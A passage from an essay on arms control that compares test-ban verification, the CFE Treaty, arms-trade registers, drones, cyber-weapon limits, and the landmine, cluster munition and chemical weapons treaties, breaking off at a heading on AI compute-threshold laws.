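The test limit stayed at 150 kilotons for two decades, although seismologists could detect much smaller tests even in 1974. By 1989 one array could probably detect an explosion of 0.1 kilotons. The limit then went straight to zero, which no seismic network can verify. If better detection had driven the limits down, they would probably have fallen in steps as the instruments improved.

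The timing fits a political explanation much better. The Cold War ended, Congress ordered a halt to American testing in 1992, and in 1995 governments committed to finishing a test ban by 1996 as part of the deal that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. The dispute over Soviet yields also fits, because the US government had the right correction for years before it was willing to use it.

Detection did matter in 1963, when a dispute over inspections kept underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Better detection also means that a country testing in secret could now develop fairly small warheads at most, rather than large ones. But the Senate has not reconsidered its 1999 vote against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, even though the monitoring network has improved since then. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting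 that treaty, and it said it was not seeking to ratify it.

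## Why conventional weapons have treaty limits and cyber tools do not

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) limited weapons that an inspector could count by walking around a base. Twenty-two countries signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990: the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Nobody can count cyber tools that way, and no treaty limits them. Governments have also declined to bind themselves to cyber rules that wouldn't require counting tools, so the difficulty of verification, the obvious explanation for the difference, may not be the only one.

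### Five types of heavy equipment

The treaty's most urgent aim was to prevent a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe, so the negotiators limited the equipment an army needs for such attacks. Each limit applied to an alliance's combined equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. The definitions and figures below come from the treaty text on the FAS website.

| Type | What counted | Limit for each alliance |
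|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Tracked, at least 16.5 tonnes empty, with a gun of at least 75 mm | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles, and other armoured vehicles of at least 6 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 mm | 30,000 |
| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 100 mm | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | Fixed-wing aircraft with weapons for attacking targets, except basic trainers | 6,800 |
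| Attack helicopters | Helicopters with guided weapons and a built-in aiming system | 2,000 |

The 81 mm and 82 mm mortars that infantry carry fell below the artillery threshold. Shoulder-fired missiles, machine guns and mines weren't on the list. The treaty also didn't limit helicopters armed only with guns and unguided rockets, or troop carriers belonging to internal security forces. Most of these omissions were not gaps, given the treaty's aim. A light mortar can kill people a few kilometres away, but an army without tanks can't use mortars to overrun a country.

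The negotiators also made it hard to build just below the thresholds. The definition of a tank began with a general description of what tanks do, which took precedence over the figures for weight and gun size, according to the State Department analysis in the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991). If a country fielded a new vehicle with a smaller but more capable gun, the parties could decide to count it as a tank. They had already agreed to count the Centauro, an Italian wheeled vehicle still in development. But all the parties had to agree to any such change. The negotiators also left out one Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun, which could fire like artillery but not accurately.

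Moving equipment outside the treaty's scope was easier than redesigning it. Before signing, the Soviet Union sent tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where no limits applied. It then claimed that equipment in naval infantry and coastal defence units was exempt. After the other parties objected, the Soviet government accepted legal obligations for those units in June 1991, but made only a political commitment about the weapons beyond the Urals.

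### Inspections for large weapons

Each country told the others where it kept its equipment and had to accept a yearly quota of inspections equal to 10 to 20 per cent of its declared units and facilities. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that a country could not refuse these inspections. It could refuse a "challenge" inspection of another area, but then had to give the other side reasonable assurance that no treaty-limited equipment was there.

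These quotas were enough to catch cheating large enough to matter militarily. If a country kept extra tanks at 20 of its declared sites and inspectors visited 15 per cent of all its sites at random, they would have a 96 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.85^20). A country could probably hide a few dozen tanks at a single site, but it would need thousands for a surprise offensive.

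Inspectors had no automatic right to enter a building whose doors were less than two metres wide, or to open small containers. The host had to declare whether any treaty-limited equipment was inside and take steps to satisfy the inspectors. This protected military secrets and hardly weakened verification, because a tank won't fit through such a door. A limit on shoulder-fired missiles would have required inspectors to look in every storeroom and crate, where they would have learned much more about the host's army.

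The parties to the CFE Treaty had eliminated more than 58,000 weapons by May 1996, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) puts the total after 20 years at more than 72,000, with over 5,500 inspections. The treaty was only partly responsible. Economic and strategic pressures drove many of the cuts, according to the Federation's history. Russia's holdings west of the Urals fell from 42,692 in July 1992 to about 25,000 in November 1995, but it could not have afforded to keep them all anyway. So the treaty limited weapons that were easy to count, at a time when most of their owners wanted fewer of them.

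The collapse of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) had nothing to do with small weapons. The treaty set limits for two alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its former members later joined NATO. A revised version in 1999 would have given each country its own limits, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). When it massed its army around Ukraine in early 2022, it had been refusing CFE inspections for 14 years. NATO responded to the withdrawal by saying that its members could not keep observing a treaty that Russia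 ignored and would suspend it too. Sullivan's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (2023) dates the American suspension to 7 December.

### The same list for the arms trade

Two agreements reuse the CFE categories to monitor or control sales instead of ownership. The General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and asks governments to report their imports and exports to it each year. The register has seven categories: the five CFE types, warships, and missiles with their launchers. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, covers the same seven and adds small arms such as rifles.

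Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a government must refuse an export if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or attacks on civilians. It must also assess less certain risks, such as serious violations of human rights. The treaty had 113 parties in early 2024 but no body to enforce it, according to the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed but said in 2019 that it would not ratify.

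Small arms are easier to include in a trade treaty than in a cap on holdings. An official who licenses a shipment of rifles needs to know what is in it and who is buying it, but nobody has to count the rifles the buyer already has. In 2003, governments also lowered the Register's artillery threshold from 100 mm, the same as in the CFE Treaty, to 75 mm.

### Where small drones fall

The most important small weapon in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, usually into the target. Many cost a few hundred dollars. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), citing the French Institute of International Relations, reports that drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025. One Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters that his tank now stays under netting and works as a fixed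 gun. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a higher figure from Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, but it is a share of strikes, many of which injure nobody.

FPV drones fit badly into the trade lists. In 2016 a United Nations expert group recommended adding armed drones to the Register's combat aircraft category. That category suits a large drone that fires missiles and returns to base, but a small quadcopter carrying a grenade into a trench is much less clearly a combat aircraft. The missile category includes remotely piloted craft that work like missiles, provided they can fly at least 25 kilometres. Many FPV drones can't fly that far, though the Shahed, a long-range drone that Russia crashes into Ukrainian cities, easily can.

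Even a perfect definition would miss most of these drones, because Russia and Ukraine build their own from motors, cameras and circuit boards that also go into hobby drones. Ukraine made well over a million drones in 2024. A register of arms sales doesn't record weapons that an army builds at home, and customs officers can't tell whether a shipment of small electric motors is for hobby drones or military ones.

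The Arms Trade Treaty is also slow to change. It requires national definitions to be no narrower than those in the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms were in December 2014, so later additions to the Register don't automatically bind the treaty's parties. Control Arms' *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026) records a suggestion that the parties hold informal talks on gaps in the treaty's coverage of weapons. Russia, which isn't a party, has told a United Nations committee that it is sceptical of widening the Register.

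Whether this is a gap depends on the agreement. It clearly is one for the Arms Trade Treaty, which exists partly to reduce human suffering. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports that at least 293 civilians were killed and 1,990 injured in Ukraine in June 2026, though missiles and other weapons caused some of these casualties.

It is not obvious whether a successor to the CFE Treaty should limit small drones. They have mostly made offensives harder, which was the treaty's aim, but they can also carry out surprise attacks. In June 2025 Ukraine hid more than a hundred of them in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and used them to hit bombers at airfields. A cap like the CFE limit of 6,800 combat aircraft would do little to prevent such attacks, because armies use up drones like ammunition and can replace thousands in a month.

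### Why code is harder to limit than a drone

A cyber weapon normally needs a way into the target's computers, often an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and a program to run once inside. Borghard and Lonergan (2018) argue in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* that governments have not limited such weapons because they can't measure each other's strength, predict what new tools will do, monitor compliance or punish violations.

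The first difficulty in measuring cyber tools is counting them. Two tanks are roughly twice as useful as one, but a second copy of a program adds nothing, and anyone can make a thousand copies in a moment. Once a country destroyed a missile under the INF Treaty, it no longer had that missile, whereas a country that deleted a program in front of inspectors could still have another copy on a memory stick.

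Cyber tools also lack what Borghard and Lonergan call "universal lethality", since many work only against one kind of system. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, spread to many thousands of computers but damaged only machinery with the particular controllers it targeted. Counting a country's programs would therefore be a poor way to measure what it could do with them. The skill of its hackers would be a better measure, but skill is very hard to limit by treaty.

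Secrecy makes bargaining harder still. A government can show a rival the missiles it would give up, and they will still work. If it reveals an exploit, the rival can fix the flaw, so even a private offer to trade away a cyber tool could ruin it.

This argument is right about negotiations, but exposed tools lose their value more slowly than it claims. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but in May and June two destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, still used EternalBlue to spread between computers whose owners hadn't installed it. The episode also shows a different problem for arms control, since others can obtain and use a copy of a state's cyber weapon while the state still has its own.

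Cyber weapons are also hard to tell from legitimate tools. Security testers hired to break into a company's network use some of the same software as criminals. The Stimson Center summarises the objection that many programs become weapons only when someone uses them in a particular way. An inspector who found such a program on a military computer would still have to work out what its owner meant to do with it. Together, these features put cyber weapons in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone".

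### The inspection problem

A programmer can write malicious code almost anywhere, so thorough inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and they would learn where those networks were weak. Borghard and Lonergan point out that such an inspection could break the agreement it was meant to enforce, because it would give the inspectors what they needed for an attack.

The alternative is to monitor from outside, as satellites did by photographing missile silos. But to see a rival's cyber arsenal, a state has to break into the rival's computers. The rival may not be able to tell whether the intruder is checking compliance, stealing secrets or preparing an attack. If it assumes an attack is coming, monitoring could start the conflict that the treaty was meant to prevent.

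Coe and Vaynman's model suggests how serious this is. In the earlier example, successful cheating brought a gain of 10, and a secret attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success. If that chance rises to 20 per cent, the watching state must catch 94 per cent of attempts instead of 39. At 25 per cent, even perfect detection of the remaining attempts is not enough, because too many succeed before anyone can catch them. Cyber tools are quick and easy to make in secret, so a secret attempt to make them should have a high chance of success.

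A secret stock of exploits, however, probably brings a much smaller gain than a secret nuclear weapon. If the gain is 4 instead of 10, a deal can hold despite a 50 per cent chance of successful cheating, provided the watcher catches 90 per cent of the rest. That rate would still be extremely hard to achieve when the watcher has to find files on someone else's computers.

Limits on cyber tools would also be hard to enforce. Months may pass before anyone notices an intrusion. The victim then has to establish who attacked it and persuade other governments, some of which can't check the evidence themselves. It also has to find a proportionate response, and may have no suitable cyber operation ready.

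### Limits on targets instead of tools

Supporters of a cyber treaty accept most of this and propose limits on using cyber weapons instead of on possessing them. States could promise, for example, not to attack first, or never to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear plants. Nobody would have to define a cyber weapon in advance or search a government's networks for one. The Stimson Center also favours rules on behaviour and its results, with a separate agreement for each problem instead of one broad treaty.

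A ban of this kind would use a purpose criterion, so it would cover all smaller tools too. Violations would also be easier to recognise, because investigators can see that a hospital's computers have stopped working without knowing how many exploits a country has.

To enforce a treaty on cyber tools, its members would need to know who was responsible for an attack. Supporters of such a treaty argue that investigators can often identify the source of a major attack if they have enough time, because few governments have the skill and the motive. A government that wants to retaliate within hours may not have that time, but a treaty body could spend a year investigating. Several countries could also pool their evidence, which would make the finding harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation.

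A hacker who has broken into a power company to gather information can often use the same access to shut it down. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, and they believed it was preparing for sabotage in a possible war. China denied involvement. A treaty that banned only sabotage would allow this kind of preparation, while one that also banned break-ins would outlaw much ordinary espionage, which no major power wants to give up.

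The United States and China have tried drawing the line by purpose. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms. They did not restrict spying for national security. The security company FireEye reported the next year that it was seeing far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, though the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The deal may have helped for a while, but it doesn't show that a promise without enforcement will last.

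### Export controls on hacking tools

The closest thing to a control on cyber weapons themselves is an export rule. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, expanded their common list to cover equipment and software for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it. The members were mainly worried about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. They did not list the intrusion software itself, partly so that people would not need an export licence to travel with an infected computer.

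In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to put this into effect, and security researchers objected strongly. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may need to send the company a working exploit to prove it. Under the proposal, sending it could have required a licence, and so could a discussion between an American company's engineers and their colleagues abroad. The controls on attack tools would therefore have slowed the repair of flaws.

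The US government withdrew the proposal and renegotiated with its partners. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and clarified that ordinary software updates were not covered. The exemptions depend on the purpose of the exchange, since the code in a bug report may be identical to the code in an attack.

The controls don't restrict what member governments develop or use themselves. China and Israel are not members, though Israel follows much of the list, and companies in non-member countries can still sell the same tools.

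Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the same market, in which companies sell spyware and other hacking services. In April 2025 more than 20 governments backed a voluntary code of practice on regulating these companies and on how governments themselves buy and use their products. The code accepts that police forces and intelligence agencies will remain customers.

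### UN norms and the new permanent forum

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on 11 norms of behaviour in cyberspace. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure through cyber operations that violate its obligations under international law. Another protects the teams that respond to computer emergencies. That December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms.

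In the same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia had helped write the norms, and it denies carrying out such attacks. The norms are voluntary, so breaking one has no legal consequence of its own. Their reference to international law also lets a government argue that its operation was lawful and therefore acceptable.

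In July 2025, after four years of talks, a later working group agreed to set up a permanent UN forum called the Global Mechanism (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). The forum held an organisational meeting in March 2026 and its first full session from 20 to 24 July. It covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weaker defences (EEAS, *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, 2026). UNODA lists the first meetings of the forum's specialist groups for 7 to 11 December.

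Participants in the UN Global Mechanism disagree about its purpose. Russia used the July session to press for legally binding agreements, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian information security association. The European Union wants states to implement existing norms and international law first. Western governments have long suspected that a Russian-style treaty on "information security" would help governments justify censorship. The forum works by consensus, and Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that it could stall if members take consensus to mean unanimity. The next general review is due in 2030, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

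### Operations below the use of force

Existing law forbids the worst cyberattacks. The UN Charter bans the use of force between states and allows a state to defend itself against an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, so the threshold for an armed attack is higher than the threshold for a use of force. Neither threshold is a measured value like a ship's tonnage, so lawyers have to judge each case by its effects.

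The *Tallinn Manual*, written by legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of conventional weapons. An operation that kills people or destroys property on a significant scale is a use of force. The experts agreed that Stuxnet qualified because it physically broke machines, but they disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

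In most cyber operations, hackers copy files, lock them for ransom, publish stolen emails or make a service unavailable for a few hours, without causing physical damage. NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017, by an American estimate, and the United States and Britain blamed Russia for it. But it mostly wiped data, and neither government treated it as an armed attack.

These operations can still break other rules, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Governments disagree about how far those rules extend. France considers that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty, while Britain doesn't accept that international law contains a separate rule against such violations. Even when an operation is clearly illegal, a victim that has not suffered an armed attack may normally respond only with countermeasures that don't involve force.

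This encourages attackers to stay below the line, much as the 10,000-ton limit encouraged navies to build cruisers just under it. An attacker can erase a company's records instead of wrecking its machinery, or switch the power back on before anyone dies. US Cyber Command complained in 2018 that rivals were continuously operating below the threshold of armed conflict, and it responded by operating there more actively itself. Uncertainty about where the line lies may discourage some attacks close to it, while a clear line would let attackers know how far they could safely go.

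### Verification or usefulness

The difficulty of verification is a good explanation for why cyber tools have no cap. Even two governments that wanted one could not check compliance without exposing their networks. The CFE Treaty depended on declared sites, slow production and weapons too big to fit through a narrow door, and code has no equivalent of these.

But the difficulty of verification can't explain why states have refused to make the 2015 norms binding. A legal ban on attacking hospitals or power grids would not require inspecting arsenals, and investigators have identified the likely culprits in several major cases. States have also signed treaties they could not verify, such as the 1972 ban on possessing biological weapons, which provided for no inspections. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons, partly because its officials saw little military use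 for them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built an enormous programme. The lack of verification seriously weakened the treaty, but it had not stopped governments from signing.

Existing cyber agreements mostly avoid restricting what governments want to keep doing. The Wassenaar controls apply to exports, the Pall Mall code to the commercial market for hacking tools, and the 2015 deal between Obama and Xi to the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain, which the United States said it didn't practise. None of them restricts espionage. Cyber tools are useful every day in peacetime, unlike tanks or nuclear warheads, so a government that gave them up would notice the loss immediately.

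States' wish to keep using these tools therefore probably explains more than the difficulty of verification does, at least for the lack of binding rules on targets. The two causes are hard to separate completely. A government wants to keep its access to a rival's power grid partly because it can't be sure the rival has given up access to its own. Better ways of tracing attacks could reduce that fear over time, but they would not make intelligence agencies less interested in reading other governments' communications.

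## Treaties that cover small weapons: landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons

Most governments have given up anti-personnel landmines, although these are nearly as easy to hide as a cyber tool on a memory stick. The Soviet PFM-1, a plastic mine that aircraft scatter in large numbers, weighs about 75 grams and can blow off a foot. The 1997 landmine treaty bans it. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions covers bomblets that fit in a hand, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers poisons even in gram quantities. These treaties are hard to explain if arms control is generally biased towards restricting large weapons.

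### How the landmine ban came about

Armies lay anti-personnel mines to slow infantry and to stop enemy engineers from clearing anti-vehicle mines by hand. The mines stay live after the war ends, and by the early 1990s they were maiming farmers and children in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They presented mines as a humanitarian problem, so the debate focused more on amputees than on the balance between rival armies.

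Governments first took the issue to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum in Geneva that works by consensus and now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. In May 1996 it agreed only on restrictions, including a requirement that every anti-personnel mine contain enough metal for a detector to find, equivalent to 8 grams of iron.

That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a total ban. The final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no single country could block the text. The United States wanted exceptions for Korea and for mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December 1997.

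The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. The definition has no minimum size, so making a mine smaller doesn't exempt it from the ban. The treaty still allows anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. An anti-vehicle mine can destroy a bus full of civilians, so the treaty does leave a gap, but it is for larger weapons rather than smaller ones.

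The landmine treaty provides for no routine inspections. Members report on their own stocks each year, and campaigners publish a yearly survey. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state will keep its word even when nobody can catch it cheating, as long as a successful cheat gains no more than the deal is worth (*G* ≤ *S*). A few thousand hidden mines won't win a war, so the model suggests that these limited checks might be enough. Cheating with smaller weapons is harder to detect, but it can also bring less advantage.

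### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters explosive bomblets. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The UN estimated that Israel fired as many as four million bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. When the Geneva forum failed to agree on a ban that November, Norway copied the Canadian method. It gathered 46 willing governments in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

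The Convention on Cluster Munitions uses thresholds, but they exempt the larger bomblets. A bomblet counts only if it weighs less than 20 kilograms. The treaty also exempts a weapon with fewer than ten bomblets if each one weighs more than 4 kilograms, is designed to find and hit a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Some European armies have kept anti-tank shells that meet these conditions. The thresholds match the harm, because the danger to civilians comes mainly from scattering many small explosives that don't all go off.

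In 2011 the United States backed an agreement in the Geneva forum that was weaker than the 2008 treaty. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but let countries keep many newer ones. Some of the countries with the largest stockpiles might have joined. About 50 governments rejected it because they thought it would legitimize weapons that the 2008 treaty had just outlawed. It isn't clear that they were right, because countries outside the 2008 treaty now cause nearly all the new casualties.

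### Members, outsiders and casualties

The membership figures below come from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) and Mines Action Canada (2026), and the number of mines destroyed comes from Landmine Monitor (2025).

| | Landmine treaty | Cluster munitions treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112 |
| Destroyed by members | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets |
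| Recorded casualties in 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |

The casualty figures in the landmine column cover both mines and other leftover explosives, which together killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999, nine a day in 2013 and 19 a day in 2025. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused only 1,540 of the casualties in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor, while improvised ones caused 2,077. The treaty's definition covers improvised mines too, but the armed groups that make most of them can't join the treaty. Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined, accounted for half of all casualties in 2025.

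The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel belong to neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Older estimates put the mine stocks of countries outside the landmine treaty at up to 50 million, more than half of them Russian. The negotiators got a strict ban by accepting that these countries would stay out.

Members of the cluster munitions treaty have kept to it well. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 927 people in Ukraine in 2025, but neither Russia nor Ukraine is a member. Compliance with the landmine treaty is less complete. Greece and Ukraine still hold mines they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010 respectively, and Thailand has accused Cambodia of laying new ones, which Cambodia denies.

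The landmine ban also seems to have influenced the United States, an important country outside the treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States stopped producing the mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also did not supply them to anyone until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. In December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lets American commanders use mines with a limited active life anywhere in the world.

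### Why countries bordering Russia left

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They argued in the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland soon followed. The three Baltic exits took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Before these withdrawals, every NATO country except the United States was a member. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

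The five countries objected that Russia had never joined, so the treaty restricted the likely defenders but not the likely attacker. None of them based its case on cheating by other members. The ministers also called the mines effective and relatively cheap, according to Militarnyi's *Baltic Defense Ministers Support Their Countries’ Withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty*.

Finland's plans suggest how quickly a country can reverse a ban on a simple weapon. It joined the landmine ban treaty in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by 2015. It now intends to buy a million new ones for around €100 each, with production starting in Finland by 2028 (Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* (2026)). Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said about half a dozen Finnish companies could make them, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat*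 (2026). Some of these companies are machining firms, not arms manufacturers.

Ukraine provides stronger evidence that armies find mines useful, because it was still a member when Russia invaded. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension, and a country at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war is over. Landmine Monitor had found growing signs that Ukraine was using banned mines. Russian minefields had badly slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, though much of the effect came from anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits.

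The five exits may mean less than they appear to. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence described the decision as a "strategic message", which would have some value even if no soldier ever laid a mine. Abramson lists Finland, Lithuania and Poland as planning to produce mines, but not Estonia or Latvia. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 conflicts found that anti-personnel mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome.

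The withdrawals show that governments expect mines to be useful against a Russian invasion, but not that mines would be. Still, the expectation is enough to endanger the treaty. Many members joined when they saw little need for mines, and five changed their minds when war seemed possible.

### A ban on chemicals according to their purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer to negotiate, with more than a decade of talks in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that requires consensus. But the treaty has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Israel has signed but not ratified it, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

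Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s made a ban more urgent. The big armies were also losing interest in gas, since troops with masks and protective suits can survive it and the wind can blow it back. In 1991 the United States gave up the right to use chemical weapons even in retaliation. Chemical companies helped design inspections that would protect their trade secrets. Treaty members have since destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they declared, and the United States finished destroying its stocks in July 2023.

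The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a list of banned poisons, because many poisons are ordinary industrial goods. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but it was also one of the first gases that armies used in the First World War. Under the treaty, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

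This definition has no minimum amount, and it covers chemicals that the negotiators had never heard of. Novichok nerve agents were not on the treaty's lists when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Chlorine still isn't on the lists, but investigators from the treaty's organisation, the OPCW, concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had broken the ban by dropping chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma, killing 43 people.

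### Where amounts come back

Inspectors can't check the purpose of every drum of chemicals in the world, so the treaty uses thresholds to decide which plants they inspect. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. A site that exceeds the annual amounts below must declare its activity or accept inspections.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
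|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin and mustard gas, made for research or medicine | 100 grams | 100 grams |
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Other toxic agents in Schedule 2 | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Ingredients for weapons in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

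Each country may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for all permitted purposes combined.

These thresholds rise with a chemical's civilian use. Few businesses need sarin, while factories make enormous quantities of phosgene for plastics. A plant below a threshold gets less scrutiny, but its owner still may not make a weapon. The naval treaties, by contrast, allowed a cruiser of 9,990 tons.

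The thresholds still leave a gap in monitoring. In 1995, before the treaty came into force, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a few litres of impure sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Thresholds of a tonne or more are much better suited to finding a national weapons programme than a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, whatever the amount involved, but by 2024 no government had requested one.

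### Law enforcement and the Moscow theatre siege

The broadest exception in the Chemical Weapons Convention is for law enforcement. It allows police to use riot-control agents such as tear gas, whose effects must wear off soon after exposure ends. But the text permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which suggests that other chemicals may be allowed too. The wording is broad partly because some countries execute prisoners by lethal injection.

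In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian forces pumped an aerosol through the building to knock everyone out, then stormed it. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the chemical and the poor medical care that followed. Russia said it had used a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. British government scientists later tested survivors' clothing and urine and found traces of two fentanyl derivatives, carfentanil and remifentanil.

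An anaesthetist adjusts the dose for each patient and watches their breathing. Nobody can do that when a drug is released into a crowd, because people near a vent inhale far more than people farther away, and a dose that puts one person to sleep can stop another from breathing. In 2007 the British Medical Association concluded that no drug existed that could safely incapacitate people in this way.

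Russia could argue that freeing hostages was law enforcement, a purpose for which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals. Leaving this exception vague had helped the negotiators win almost universal membership, and for 19 years the treaty's members did not settle whether Russia was right. In December 2021 they voted 85 to 10, with Russia opposed, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the exception. The decision narrowed the gap but set no limit on quantity. It interprets the treaty without amending it, and it applies only to aerosols, so it doesn't cover drugs in a dart.

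### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use them. The ban applies in war because soldiers under attack can't easily tell tear gas from a deadlier chemical and might respond with one. Tear gas can also help to kill people by driving them out of shelter.

Ukraine says Russian drones do this by dropping gas grenades into trenches. By mid-2025 it had reported about 9,000 chemical attacks since the invasion. In May 2024, the US government accused Russia of using both riot-control agents and chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 choking agent. That November, the OPCW confirmed that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained the tear gas CS, but its mandate did not include identifying who had used it. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

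The United States also reads the rule more narrowly than many other members. A 1975 presidential order allows American troops to use tear gas in some defensive situations in war, such as when an enemy hides behind civilians. The Senate insisted on keeping the order when it approved the treaty.

Members must tell the OPCW which riot-control agents they hold, but not how much of each. Declared quantities would be of limited help anyway, because an army can use the same grenades as the police, dropping them on a trench instead of throwing them at a crowd.

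## AI laws that apply above a training-compute threshold

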